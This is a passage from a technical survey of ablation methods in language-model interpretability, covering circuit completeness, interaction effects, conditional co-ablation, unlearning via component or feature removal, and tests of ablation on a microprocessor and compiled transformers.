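Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the two. They removed ten random subsets, each entire class of heads, and ten subsets that they built head by head to make the mismatch between circuit and model as large as possible.

The random subsets and the whole classes produced only small mismatches, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The subsets built up head by head produced mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference, so the circuit matched the model very poorly after those removals. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. This search can miss subsets with larger mismatches, so the true maximum may be higher.

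They ran the same test on a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the earlier heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the full circuit. But removing the same random subset or whole class of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit was enough to reveal a mismatch, with the model doing much better. Adding the backups fixed the failures that the researchers had thought to look for, but not the worst cases, since the search still found similarly large mismatches for both circuits.

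The minimality test also depends on joint removal. To test most heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out the others in the same class, then checked whether the head itself made a difference. A few heads needed a more carefully chosen knockout set. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its normal value in some such test, though several of the effects were small.

### Circuits as logic gates

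*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit as a set of gates, which correspond to the rows of the table. Each gate consists of a receiving component and the edges that feed it. An AND gate needs all its edges, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions.

As in Heimersheim and Nanda's three-component example, noising finds every edge of an AND gate but can miss those of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Both methods find the edges of an ADDER. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and sort the edges:

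- found only by noising: AND
- found only by denoising: OR
- found by both: ADDER

A faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, and most searches tend to stop once they have found these. For its removal to disable the behaviour, a circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it ruins the task. This is an easier test than Wang and colleagues' criterion, which covers the removal of every subset of the circuit.

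The combined search was tested on three tasks in GPT-2 small: indirect objects, greater-than and grammatical agreement. Each test used one of three search methods, which were ACDC, a gradient-based estimate called EAP, and EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep. At equal numbers of edges, removing a circuit found by the combined search did more damage than removing one found by noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, which, according to the paper's analysis, misses OR gates entirely when it uses only noising.

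The combined search also produced more consistent circuits. Across 30 runs with different random seeds, two 1,000-edge EdgePruning circuits for the indirect object task differed by about 90 fewer edges with the combined search than with noising alone. The reduction was about 22 edges for ACDC and about 5 for EAP. This supports the idea that some of the disagreement between repeated searches comes from arbitrary choices among interchangeable edges.

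To check the gate labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured how far the output distribution moved. For AND gates, removing two edges changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing a single edge barely changed it, and for ADDER gates, removing two changed it clearly more than removing one. In the indirect object circuit, the edges of an OR gate nearly always came from heads of the same class, while AND gates typically combined different classes. Both patterns are expected if the labels describe real structure.

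The labels still depend on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of edges, but a model need not contain equal numbers of AND and OR edges. The proportions they found varied with the search method, so they are weak evidence about the model. The combined circuits were also no more faithful than ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues describe the benefit as largely theoretical so far.

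### Interactions inside a single patch

Patching one component at a time can also hide an interaction, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Noising a head leaves the rest of the network on the normal input, while denoising leaves it on the altered one. The two measurements differ if the head's contribution depends on the other components.

In the OR example, corrupting *a* while *b* is intact (noising) has an effect of 0, and restoring *a* while *b* is corrupted (denoising) has an effect of 1. For AND, the effects are 1 and 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect minus the denoising effect the mediated interaction, INT. It is −1 for OR and +1 for AND, opposite in sign to the interaction between removals in the table.

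They also show what determines its size. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in everything that reaches later layers by other routes. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ *H* δ_B

where *H* is the average curvature of the function that turns the residual stream into the measured output. If that function is straight between the two inputs, *H* is zero and noising and denoising agree. They also nearly agree when the two prompts are very similar, because δ_M and δ_B are then small.

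The choice of altered prompt therefore affects which heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by each measurement. The rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differ in a single word. On the indirect object task it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 with Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences. With those three-name sentences, the correlation in GPT-2 Medium was 0.15.

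Neither the denoising ranking nor the noising ranking recovers the whole indirect object circuit. Head 9.9, a name mover, has the largest denoising effect, 2.575, but its noising effect is only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. Noising places all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while denoising places only one of them there, because their signals are useless unless the later heads have names to act on.

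#### Which heads depend on which

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated heads in pairs and groups to find out which ones depend on each other. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine earlier heads had a negative interaction, down to −0.503. This AND pattern fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which the S-inhibition heads pass on a signal from the earlier ones.

The name "backup heads" is less accurate. If these heads replace the name movers, their effects should grow when the name movers are removed, but three of the four that most resemble name movers (heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had almost the same effect either way. The effect of head 10.2 did grow, from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switched from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. A head's resemblance to a name mover is therefore a poor guide to whether it compensates for the name movers'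 removal.

The sign of an interaction can also mislead, because a positive interaction can mean either that one head covers for another or that one head makes another harmful. The negative name movers had positive interactions with all four S-inhibition heads, although the two groups do not replace each other. Removing head 8.6 roughly halves the harm each negative name mover does, so removing a negative name mover as well brings less benefit. Only the effects of removing each head alone distinguish the two cases.

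Interactions can also be large between a circuit and the rest of the model. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so the interaction between the two groups is −2.52 after rounding. The heads outside the circuit help a little while the circuit is working, but they push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. The same reversal occurred on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Shi and colleagues saw a similar anomaly when they removed edges. The damage from ablating a circuit can therefore include harm done by intact heads elsewhere.

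### The cost of joint tests

A real model has too many of these terms to measure them all. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, about 487,000 triples and more than 10⁴³ subsets. Researchers either choose the sets to test in advance, as Wang and colleagues did with their classes, or compute only a summary of the interactions.

The Shapley value, borrowed from game theory, is one such summary. Imagine removing all components in a random order and noting how much extra loss each one causes when its turn comes. A component's Shapley value is its average extra loss over all possible orders. In terms of interactions, it is

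φᵢ = Σ *I*(*T*) / |*T*|

where the sum runs over every set *T* that contains component *i*. Each interaction is shared equally among the components that take part in it.

In the OR example, each input has a Shapley value of 0 + ½ = ½, so the measure detects components that single removals miss. In the AND example, each input has a value of 1 − ½ = ½. Because the two cases give the same value, the Shapley value can identify components that matter but cannot show whether they replace or require each other.

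An exact calculation requires ablating every subset of components, so in practice one samples random orders in which to remove them. Each order takes one run per component and yields one measurement for each. With 1,000 orders, 144 heads would need 144,000 ablated runs per prompt, which is feasible for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one. Ghorbani and Zou applied the idea to individual neurons in 2020. However, many of the sampled runs are missing much of the network, so the average mixes a component's role in a working model with its effect in a broken one.

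#### Gradients

Gradients require far less computation, because one forward and one backward pass give a score for every component. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes from the intact state. For a smooth version of OR, *a* + *b* − *ab*, the slope with respect to *a* is 1 − *b*, which is zero when *b* is 1. A gradient estimate of the ablation effect therefore fails to detect redundant components, just as a single ablation does.

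*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) uses gradients differently. Ye trained small transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, and tested them on longer lists. Ye then ranked the components by the average size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and by the accuracy lost when each was ablated alone. The two rankings agreed fairly well on reversal, with a correlation of 0.72, but poorly on sorting, where the correlation averaged 0.27 and was −0.18 in one model.

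On a sorting task, many heads in the second layer had large gradients, although removing any one of them did little harm. Ye calls such components gradient bloats. On average, removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, but removing all of a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Joint removal reduced accuracy to zero in two of the ten models, but in another it lowered accuracy by only 14 points, compared with an average of 9 points for single removals.

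The relevant prediction for the damage from joint removal is the sum of the single drops. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the single removals predict, but that figure divides the joint drop by the average single drop. Ye's counts imply about 3.5 such attention heads per model, so if the joint test removed all of them, the sum would be roughly 11 points and the ratio about 4. Accuracy here also requires the whole list to be right, and such all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate interactions, as in the probability example.

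Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these heads. The joint removals suggest that the single ablations undervalued them at least as much. On sorting, removing the top two bloats lowered accuracy by 25.4 points on average, while removing the top two "hidden heroes", the components with small gradients and large single effects, lowered it by 13.9. On reversal, removing the heroes did more damage, lowering accuracy by 36.4 points compared with 10.1 for the bloats. A ranking based on single ablations is a doubtful standard for judging gradients when components are redundant.

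### Conditional co-ablation

Another way to reduce the computation is to remove one fixed set of components and see which others become more important. Conditional co-ablation, a method from July 2026, does this systematically. The experimenter chooses a primary set, such as the three name movers, and measures the effect of ablating each remaining head, first in the intact model and then with the primary set removed. Each head's score is the increase from the first measurement to the second.

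The effect is not just a change in the logit difference. If removing a head changes the logits by *v*, its size is

size(*v*) = Σ *pᵢ* (*vᵢ* − *v̄*)²

where *pᵢ* is the intact model's probability for token *i* and *v̄* is the average of *v* weighted by those probabilities. The formula covers the whole vocabulary and ignores any shift that all logits share. Because it squares the changes, it gives a high score to any head whose removal comes to disturb the predictions more, including heads that become more harmful.

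#### Why the primary set has to go

The case for the method rests on a short proof that a dormant backup can look irrelevant. Take the earlier formula, *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*, with *a* as the primary component and *b* as its backup, and add a component *c* that does not appear in the formula. All three have an activation of 1. In the intact network, removing either *b* or *c* changes nothing, and the output's gradient with respect to each is zero. A score based only on each component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect therefore cannot rank *b* above *c*. Once *a* is removed, however, removing *b* lowers the output by 1, while removing *c* still has no effect.

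The decomposition into interactions shows what the second measurement adds. With the primary set *S* removed, the effect of a head *u* is *E*(*S* ∪ {*u*}) − *E*(*S*). Every interaction that does not involve *u* cancels, and subtracting *u*'s effect in the intact model leaves

growth = Σ *I*(*R* ∪ {*u*})

where the sum runs over all non-empty subsets *R* of *S*. For three name movers and one candidate, that is three pair interactions, three triple interactions and one four-way interaction. The method obtains their total without measuring them separately, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel and go unnoticed. For the 141 other heads of GPT-2 small, it takes 283 ablated runs over the set of prompts, while measuring only the pair interactions would take 567.

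#### Results on the name movers

One test of the method used zero ablation on indirect object sentences from a single template. Removing the three name movers cut the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the total direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Joint removals show how strongly the two groups overlap:

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
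|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects within each group nearly add up. Between the groups there is an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, which is larger than either group's own effect. Testing only one group at a time would miss more than half of the joint loss.

The developers tested whether the method could find the backups without being told which heads they were by ranking the 141 candidates by growth. They scored the ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Growth scored 0.941, compared with 0.758 for the effect after removing the name movers without subtracting the intact effect, 0.665 for the best gradient-based score from the intact model, and 0.603 for single ablation. Only four of the eight backups were among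 the first eight heads, so the top of the ranking was less impressive than the AUC suggests.

The result depends on which heads are removed. The developers drew 5,000 random triples of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in how much damage their removal did, how much it changed the output, and how deep they were in the model. With these as the primary set, the average AUC was about 0.40, below chance. A head's effect therefore does not generally grow in response to damage of that size.

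The developers tested whether the selected heads carry out repair by ablating the name movers and freezing eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the ablation. Freezing the eight highest-ranked heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads, where results varied widely. But a large drop in this test is not specific to backups. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by a gradient score lowered the logit difference by 1.36, and none of those was a known backup.

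In the last test, the developers measured completeness again by comparing the loss from removing the name movers in a partial circuit with the loss from removing them in the full model. The two losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and by 0.24 after the developers added the eight highest-ranked heads, slightly better than the 0.30 for the documented circuit. They removed only one set of heads, so the result does not show how the completed circuit would perform on the subsets where Wang and colleagues' circuit failed.

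These figures come from the full text. The preprint's abstract reports an AUC of 0.815 for the best baseline and that incompleteness fell from 0.75 to 0.21. Growth recovers the backups better than the baseline in both versions, but its lead in AUC is 0.28 in the full text and 0.13 in the abstract.

#### Where the method is weaker

Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, is a cruder score, but it reduced the completeness gap further, to 0.18. Only one of the known backups ranked in the top eight, so a circuit can evidently match the model's response to one removal even with the wrong heads in it.

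The developers argue that one should also remove the selected heads along with the name movers and compare the result with removing the known backups. On average, the logit difference was 0.99 away from that target for heads selected by the growth score and 1.71 away for those selected by the cruder score. Random sets of eight heads averaged 1.24, so the growth score's advantage over chance was modest.

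The proof rules out only scores that use each component's own record in the intact model. Other evidence from the intact model can still reveal a backup. Ranking heads by how strongly they attended to the right name gave an AUC of 0.96 without any ablation, but this requires already knowing what a name mover looks like. A more general ranking, by how closely the size of a head's output rises and falls with that of the name movers, reached 0.93.

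The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The developers compared each head's growth with how much repair it carried in the freezing test, across four kinds of primary set with three prompt forms each. The correlation was positive in eleven of the twelve tests but averaged only 0.123, so a head's growth is a weak predictor of how much repair it performs.

They also tested eight other models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, on repeated sequences. In every model, removing the selected heads along with the four main induction heads did more damage than removing random ones, 6.7 times as much on average. However, removing heads chosen by a gradient score from the intact model did 6.9 times as much on average, and removing the next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the selected heads in three of the eight models. Conditioning had a clear advantage in GPT-2 small,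 but it has not yet shown one across other models.

Gradients can reduce the compute needed for the conditional comparison. The developers computed a simple gradient score for each head in the intact model and again without the name movers. Ranking heads by the difference gave an AUC of 0.911. This requires one forward and one backward pass in each state instead of two ablated runs per head. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing the two states, and much less from measuring each ablation exactly. The experimenter still has to know which primary set to remove.

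## Removing a behaviour by removing its components

Researchers use ablation to delete behaviours as well as to explain them. A deletion calls for measuring both how much of the target behaviour remains and what else changed. The second measurement is a direct test for non-local effects.

### Falling back to ordinary addition

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave language models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. A model that picks up the pattern answers 7. Gemma-2 9B, an open Google model with 42 layers of 16 attention heads each, followed the pattern on 86% of prompts after 16 examples.

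Using path patching, Ye and colleagues traced the extra step to 18 heads. By their account, eight of these detect that the answers in the examples are unexpected, six carry the "+1" to the final sum, and four combine the results. They then replaced the outputs of the six heads that carry the "+1" with the same heads' outputs on ordinary sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum on every prompt. Replacing six random heads changed little in either respect. Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B also returned to ordinary addition without the corresponding heads.

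Zero ablation also gave 0% and 100%, so the model can produce the ordinary sum without these heads. Inserting outputs taken from ordinary sums might push the model towards ordinary answers, but zero ablation adds no such signal.

In a fallback, the ablated model competently performs a different task. In a loss, it has no good answer left. For example, when Qin and colleagues masked critical neurons, the model's output became meaningless. Target accuracy is 0% in both cases, so an experimenter has to check what the model does instead to tell them apart. A fallback also differs from self-repair because the original answer does not return.

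The fallback probably occurs because the model adds first and shifts the result afterwards. When Ye and colleagues converted the residual stream into logits after each layer, the results for prompts with shifted and ordinary examples diverged notably only after layer 25. Removing the later step would then leave the ordinary sum that earlier layers had already computed. A fallback is also better evidence of what the ablated heads do than a loss of the correct answer alone, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering 7, but few would make it answer 6 every time.

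The full circuit explains less of the behaviour than these ablations suggest. Ye and colleagues measured the logit of the ordinary answer minus that of the shifted one. In the intact model this was 7.17 with ordinary examples and −1.26 with shifted ones. With shifted examples and everything outside the circuit knocked out, it was 0.56, so the circuit recovered

(7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26) = 78.4%

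of the effect. But 0.56 is still positive, which means that on average the circuit slightly prefers the ordinary answer. It would have to recover about 85% before the shifted answer came out ahead. Adding six heads that had fallen below the search's threshold raised the figure to 89%. Removing six heads is therefore enough to abolish the behaviour, but keeping only the original 18 is not quite enough to produce it.

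### Why other tasks suffer

Removing a component may harm a second task because the component serves both tasks, or because any disturbance of that size would do the same harm. In the first case, removal should harm only tasks that rely on the component. In the second, it should harm most tasks, and equally large disturbances elsewhere in the network should be about as harmful.

Several tasks use the same six heads in Gemma-2. Ye and colleagues tested the heads on multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted forward by one letter, on a cipher that shifts letters by two, and on addition in base 8. On all three tasks, ablating the heads substantially lowered accuracy and made the model give more unshifted answers. Some accuracy remained on the first two tasks, so other heads must contribute to them.

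In base-8 addition, ablating the heads improved performance on sums that didn't need them and eliminated it on those that did. A base-8 sum looks the same as the ordinary one unless the units column reaches 8. The intact model correctly left the digits alone in 93 of 100 sums that needed no adjustment, and the ablated model did so in all 100. Where both digits needed changing, the intact model changed both in 16 of 100 cases, and where only the units digit did, it changed just that digit in 14. After the ablation, both counts fell to zero. Ye and colleagues warn that zeroing such heads to make a model more truthful could also remove useful skills.

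Their random heads are a fairly weak control, because most heads probably produce nearly the same output on ordinary and off-by-one prompts, so swapping those outputs hardly disturbs the network. A stricter control would match the size of the disturbance, or at least the layers, as Huang did. The network still did ordinary addition perfectly after zero ablation, which is better evidence against general damage. But these tasks are short and artificial, and the effect on ordinary text could be different.

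### Cutting connections to reduce toxic text

An earlier study did measure the effect on ordinary text. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, tried to stop GPT-2 small from writing toxic text by ablating edges. Most circuit searches look for edges that suffice for a behaviour, but these researchers looked for a cut, a small set of edges that the behaviour cannot do without. They gave each of the model's 11,611 edges an adjustable weight and trained the weights to minimise

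loss on ordinary text − α · loss on toxic text + λ · number of edges cut

where α and λ set the balance between the three aims. One search zero-ablated 12 edges and another mean-ablated 84. The table compares the results with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters to the same two losses. A classifier scored the toxicity of the model's continuations from 0 to 1.

| Model | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
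|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

The ablations barely worsened performance on ordinary text, but they also left much of the behaviour in place. Li and colleagues wanted a high loss on toxic text. Cutting 12 edges raised that loss by only 0.07, and cutting 84 lowered it. The ablated models still predicted toxic text about as well as before, although their own continuations were less toxic.

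Fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxic continuations without increasing the loss on ordinary text presented alone. But when ordinary text followed toxic text, the loss rose from 4.6 to 7.4. A test that used only ordinary text would have missed this side effect.

The published comparison does not include cutting random sets of edges. This matters most for the worst prompts, which Li and colleagues selected because the intact model's continuations scored above 0.9 for toxicity. Almost any change to those continuations would lower the average. The fall from 0.453 to 0.328 across all toxic prompts is better evidence, but cutting random edges might also produce part of that fall.

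### Does locating a fact help to remove it?

Much of the later work tries to remove factual knowledge, usually by retraining or editing weights, which can add new behaviour as well as remove old behaviour. But many of the researchers share the assumption behind ablation, that one should intervene on the components that produce the behaviour.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they added noise to the tokens naming its subject, restored the normal MLP outputs in a few adjacent layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then edited the weights of one MLP layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers where the fact seemed to be stored.

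Hase and colleagues found that knowing where a fact was localised did little to help predict whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the localisation result raised this only to 94.8%. The main editing method left little variation to explain, since its average scores were above 96% in every tested layer except the last. But the result held for other methods and goals, including erasing a fact, with localisation never adding more than 3.2 percentage points. Locating facts by zeroing activations gave no better predictions, and localisation also failed to predict whether an edit would affect similar subjects. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information carried by others.

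Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the choice of localisation method matters. They argued that methods that measure effects on the output tend to select late components, which turn a known fact into an answer. Disabling those leaves the fact available to other components, which may still use it when the question is asked in a different form. They therefore targeted the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they identified these as the layers where simple classifiers became much better at reading the sport from the activations.

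The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B. The table shows accuracy after training selected components to forget which sport basketball players play. MMLU is a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Components trained | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Found by causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
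| Found by attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Causal tracing is the restoration method that Hase and colleagues tested, and attribution patching estimates similar effects from gradients. The random components held as many parameters as each of the first three selections, but training them barely removed the knowledge. This supports the claim that location affects how well removal works. It is weak evidence about side effects, because a model that has hardly forgotten anything would probably have little damage elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also reused training settings from causal tracing for the random components instead of tuning them separately.

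A model could do well in the first two columns of results by never saying "basketball", since it would score 0% on basketball players and could still be right about everyone else. The multiple-choice test is harder to pass this way, and targeting the lookup layers worked clearly better on it. But the resulting 11% accuracy is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, so the model may be avoiding the basketball option rather than just lacking the knowledge.

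Guo and colleagues also ran a version closer to ablation, in which they only set selected weights to zero. When every method removed the same number of weights, each could stop the model from naming basketball in the original question format, but only removing weights in the lookup layers clearly worked for multiple-choice questions too.

#### When the location is known

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) later questioned, in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, whether even perfect localisation would help. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on a dataset of questions about fictitious authors. They first restricted unlearning to 10% of the MLP value vectors, each of which is the set of outgoing weights from one hidden unit. In both models, choosing the 10% at random gave a better overall balance between forgetting and retention than choosing the 10% ranked highest by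 any of three localisation methods.

They then fixed the location in advance. After training a model on the facts to keep, they taught it the facts to forget by updating only a random 10% of its value vectors. To remove those facts, they updated either the same vectors or a different random 10%. The two choices worked about equally well. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures, none of the 16 differences was statistically significant (smallest *p* = 0.31). With five random seeds per comparison, small differences could have gone unnoticed.

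In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They planted personal details of invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, placing the details to forget and the details to keep in separate random sets of weights. They scored each unlearning method by the probability that a weight storing the details to forget showed stronger signs of change than a weight elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method removed most of the target behaviour but scored 0.515 and reduced the model's general abilities. Another method preserved those abilities but forgot the least, and stronger settings harmed the details to keep almost as much as those to forget.

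Boglioni and colleagues compared these methods with one that could change only the right weights. That method achieved strong forgetting and high retention, with a moderate loss of general ability. They then retrained the models on other personal details and prompted them repeatedly for the forgotten ones. The model with targeted changes leaked the fewest email addresses, although the best existing method protected phone and driver's licence numbers equally well.

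The two studies are compatible if changes elsewhere cancel the effect of stored knowledge without removing it. Lee and colleagues measured performance directly after unlearning, when cancellation and removal look alike. Retraining could undo the cancellation and let the knowledge resurface. Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern after replacing athletes' sports with false ones and retraining the models on half of the true answers. The models recovered up to 63% of the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers, although edits to some randomly selected components came close to 20%.

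However, Boglioni and colleagues' main comparison does not include a random set of weights of the same size. Their targeted method also used a different training objective from the others. Some of its advantage may therefore come from changing fewer weights or from the objective, rather than from changing the right weights. Repeating the retraining test with the random regions that Lee and colleagues used would help separate these explanations.

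### Removing features instead of components

Experimenters can also limit side effects by removing something more specific than a head or neuron, such as a feature found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and expresses a model's activations as sums of a few of them. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, so suppressing it doesn't affect the other functions of the same neurons.

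Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, suppressed sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters and tested the models on biology questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Suppressing a single biology-related feature could remove the ability to answer some of the questions, with minimal side effects outside biology. Removing several topics required suppressing several features at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing method that retrains the model to scramble its internal representation of the target material.

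Setting the features to zero was ineffective, so Farrell and colleagues had to give them negative values, which adds a signal in the opposite direction. Zeroing may have failed because other features carry the same information, leaving enough for the model to answer. In Li and Janson's terms, a negative value spoofs as well as deletes, so some of the side effects may come from the inserted signal rather than the loss of the feature. Overlap between features could also spread the damage. Setting random features to equally negative values would show how much of the harm comes from the size of the disturbance alone.

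*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) refines the approach by making the intervention conditional, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive sparse autoencoders to make the unlearning more selective.

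## Ablation in systems whose workings are known

When researchers ablate parts of a trained language model, they usually have no known-correct account of how it works to compare against, so a wrong explanation that passes every test can go unnoticed. They can check the method itself on systems that people designed or that are simple enough to test exhaustively.

### Knocking out transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had reconstructed the processor's 3,510 transistors from microscope photographs of the chip. Engineers understand this processor at every level, from the single transistor to the units that fetch instructions and do arithmetic. Jonas and Kording used three video games, Donkey Kong,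 Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each of three video games still ran far enough to draw its first frame.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

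The processor's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, that any program can use. The games are programs stored in memory outside the processor, so none of its transistors could be dedicated to one game. The usual inference is that the 186 transistors whose removal stops only one game are specific to that game, and that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading.

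A general-purpose part can look specific to one program if no other tested program uses it. Suppose a damaged transistor makes the chip lose the carry into the highest bit when it adds two eight-bit numbers. Then 100 + 60 comes out as 32 instead of 160, while 20 + 30 is still 50. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails to start.

The ablations gave accurate results, since the game does not start without the transistor. But comparing the game with only two others does not establish the transistor's function, because a fourth game might also need it. Claims that a head or neuron is specific to a task have the same weakness if the experimenter has tried only one or two other tasks, as in Huang's comparison of copying with addition in GPT-2 small.

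The 1,565 transistors whose ablation did no harm may still be in use. Some may matter only later in a game. Others may already have needed to be on whenever their state mattered, so forcing them on changed nothing.

Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation at every step. Circuit researchers try something similar by studying narrow tasks such as indirect object identification. One can also object that the chip is an unfair test, because a trained network stores its skills in its own weights and so could develop specialised parts. Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors in many ways, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

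### Compiled transformers

Compiled transformers resemble language models more closely. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer that executes it exactly. Researchers can therefore tell from the program which connections the model uses.

Miller and colleagues examined one such model, X-Proportion, which outputs at each position the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the sequence "x a x b", the correct outputs are 1, ½, ⅔ and ½. The model has two layers with one attention head each, but it uses only the first layer's MLP block and the second layer's head. The MLP block marks which tokens are x's, and the head averages those marks over the tokens up to the current one.

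To pick out those tokens, the head needs their positions, which it gets through a direct connection from the input embeddings. Each embedding combines a code for the token with a code for its position. The head does not use the token code from this connection, because the MLP block already supplies the token information it needs.

Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on how one ablates it. Resample ablation sends the head the embeddings of another sequence, such as "b x a a". The token codes change, but the third embedding still contains the code for position 3. The head still receives everything it uses, so the output stays the same and the connection appears unnecessary. Mean ablation gives the same result if the experimenter averages separately at each position, because the code for a given position is the same in every sequence.

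Zero ablation also deletes the position codes, so the head can no longer distinguish earlier tokens from later ones. If it then attends evenly to all four tokens, it outputs ½ everywhere, which is wrong at the first and third positions, so the connection is essential by this test.

Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, and the researcher must decide whether working out the positions is part of the task.

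The difference between the two ablations had already affected published results. Conmy and colleagues, who introduced the ACDC search method in 2023, tested it and two other methods on X-Proportion and on a model that reverses a sequence. They checked the results against a list of the connections needed under zero ablation, but all three methods used or approximated resample ablation, so none recovered the full list. Miller and colleagues instead listed the connections needed under resample ablation, and adapted two of the methods to score connections directly. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

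This result shows that the searches can work when the question is well defined. It is weaker evidence that they work on trained models, which are far larger and often contain components that duplicate or oppose one another.

### Sudden silencing and permanent lesions

Experiments on animals show a similar dependence on constant input. We understand an animal's brain less well than a compiled program, but experimenters can remove the same area in two ways and compare the results.

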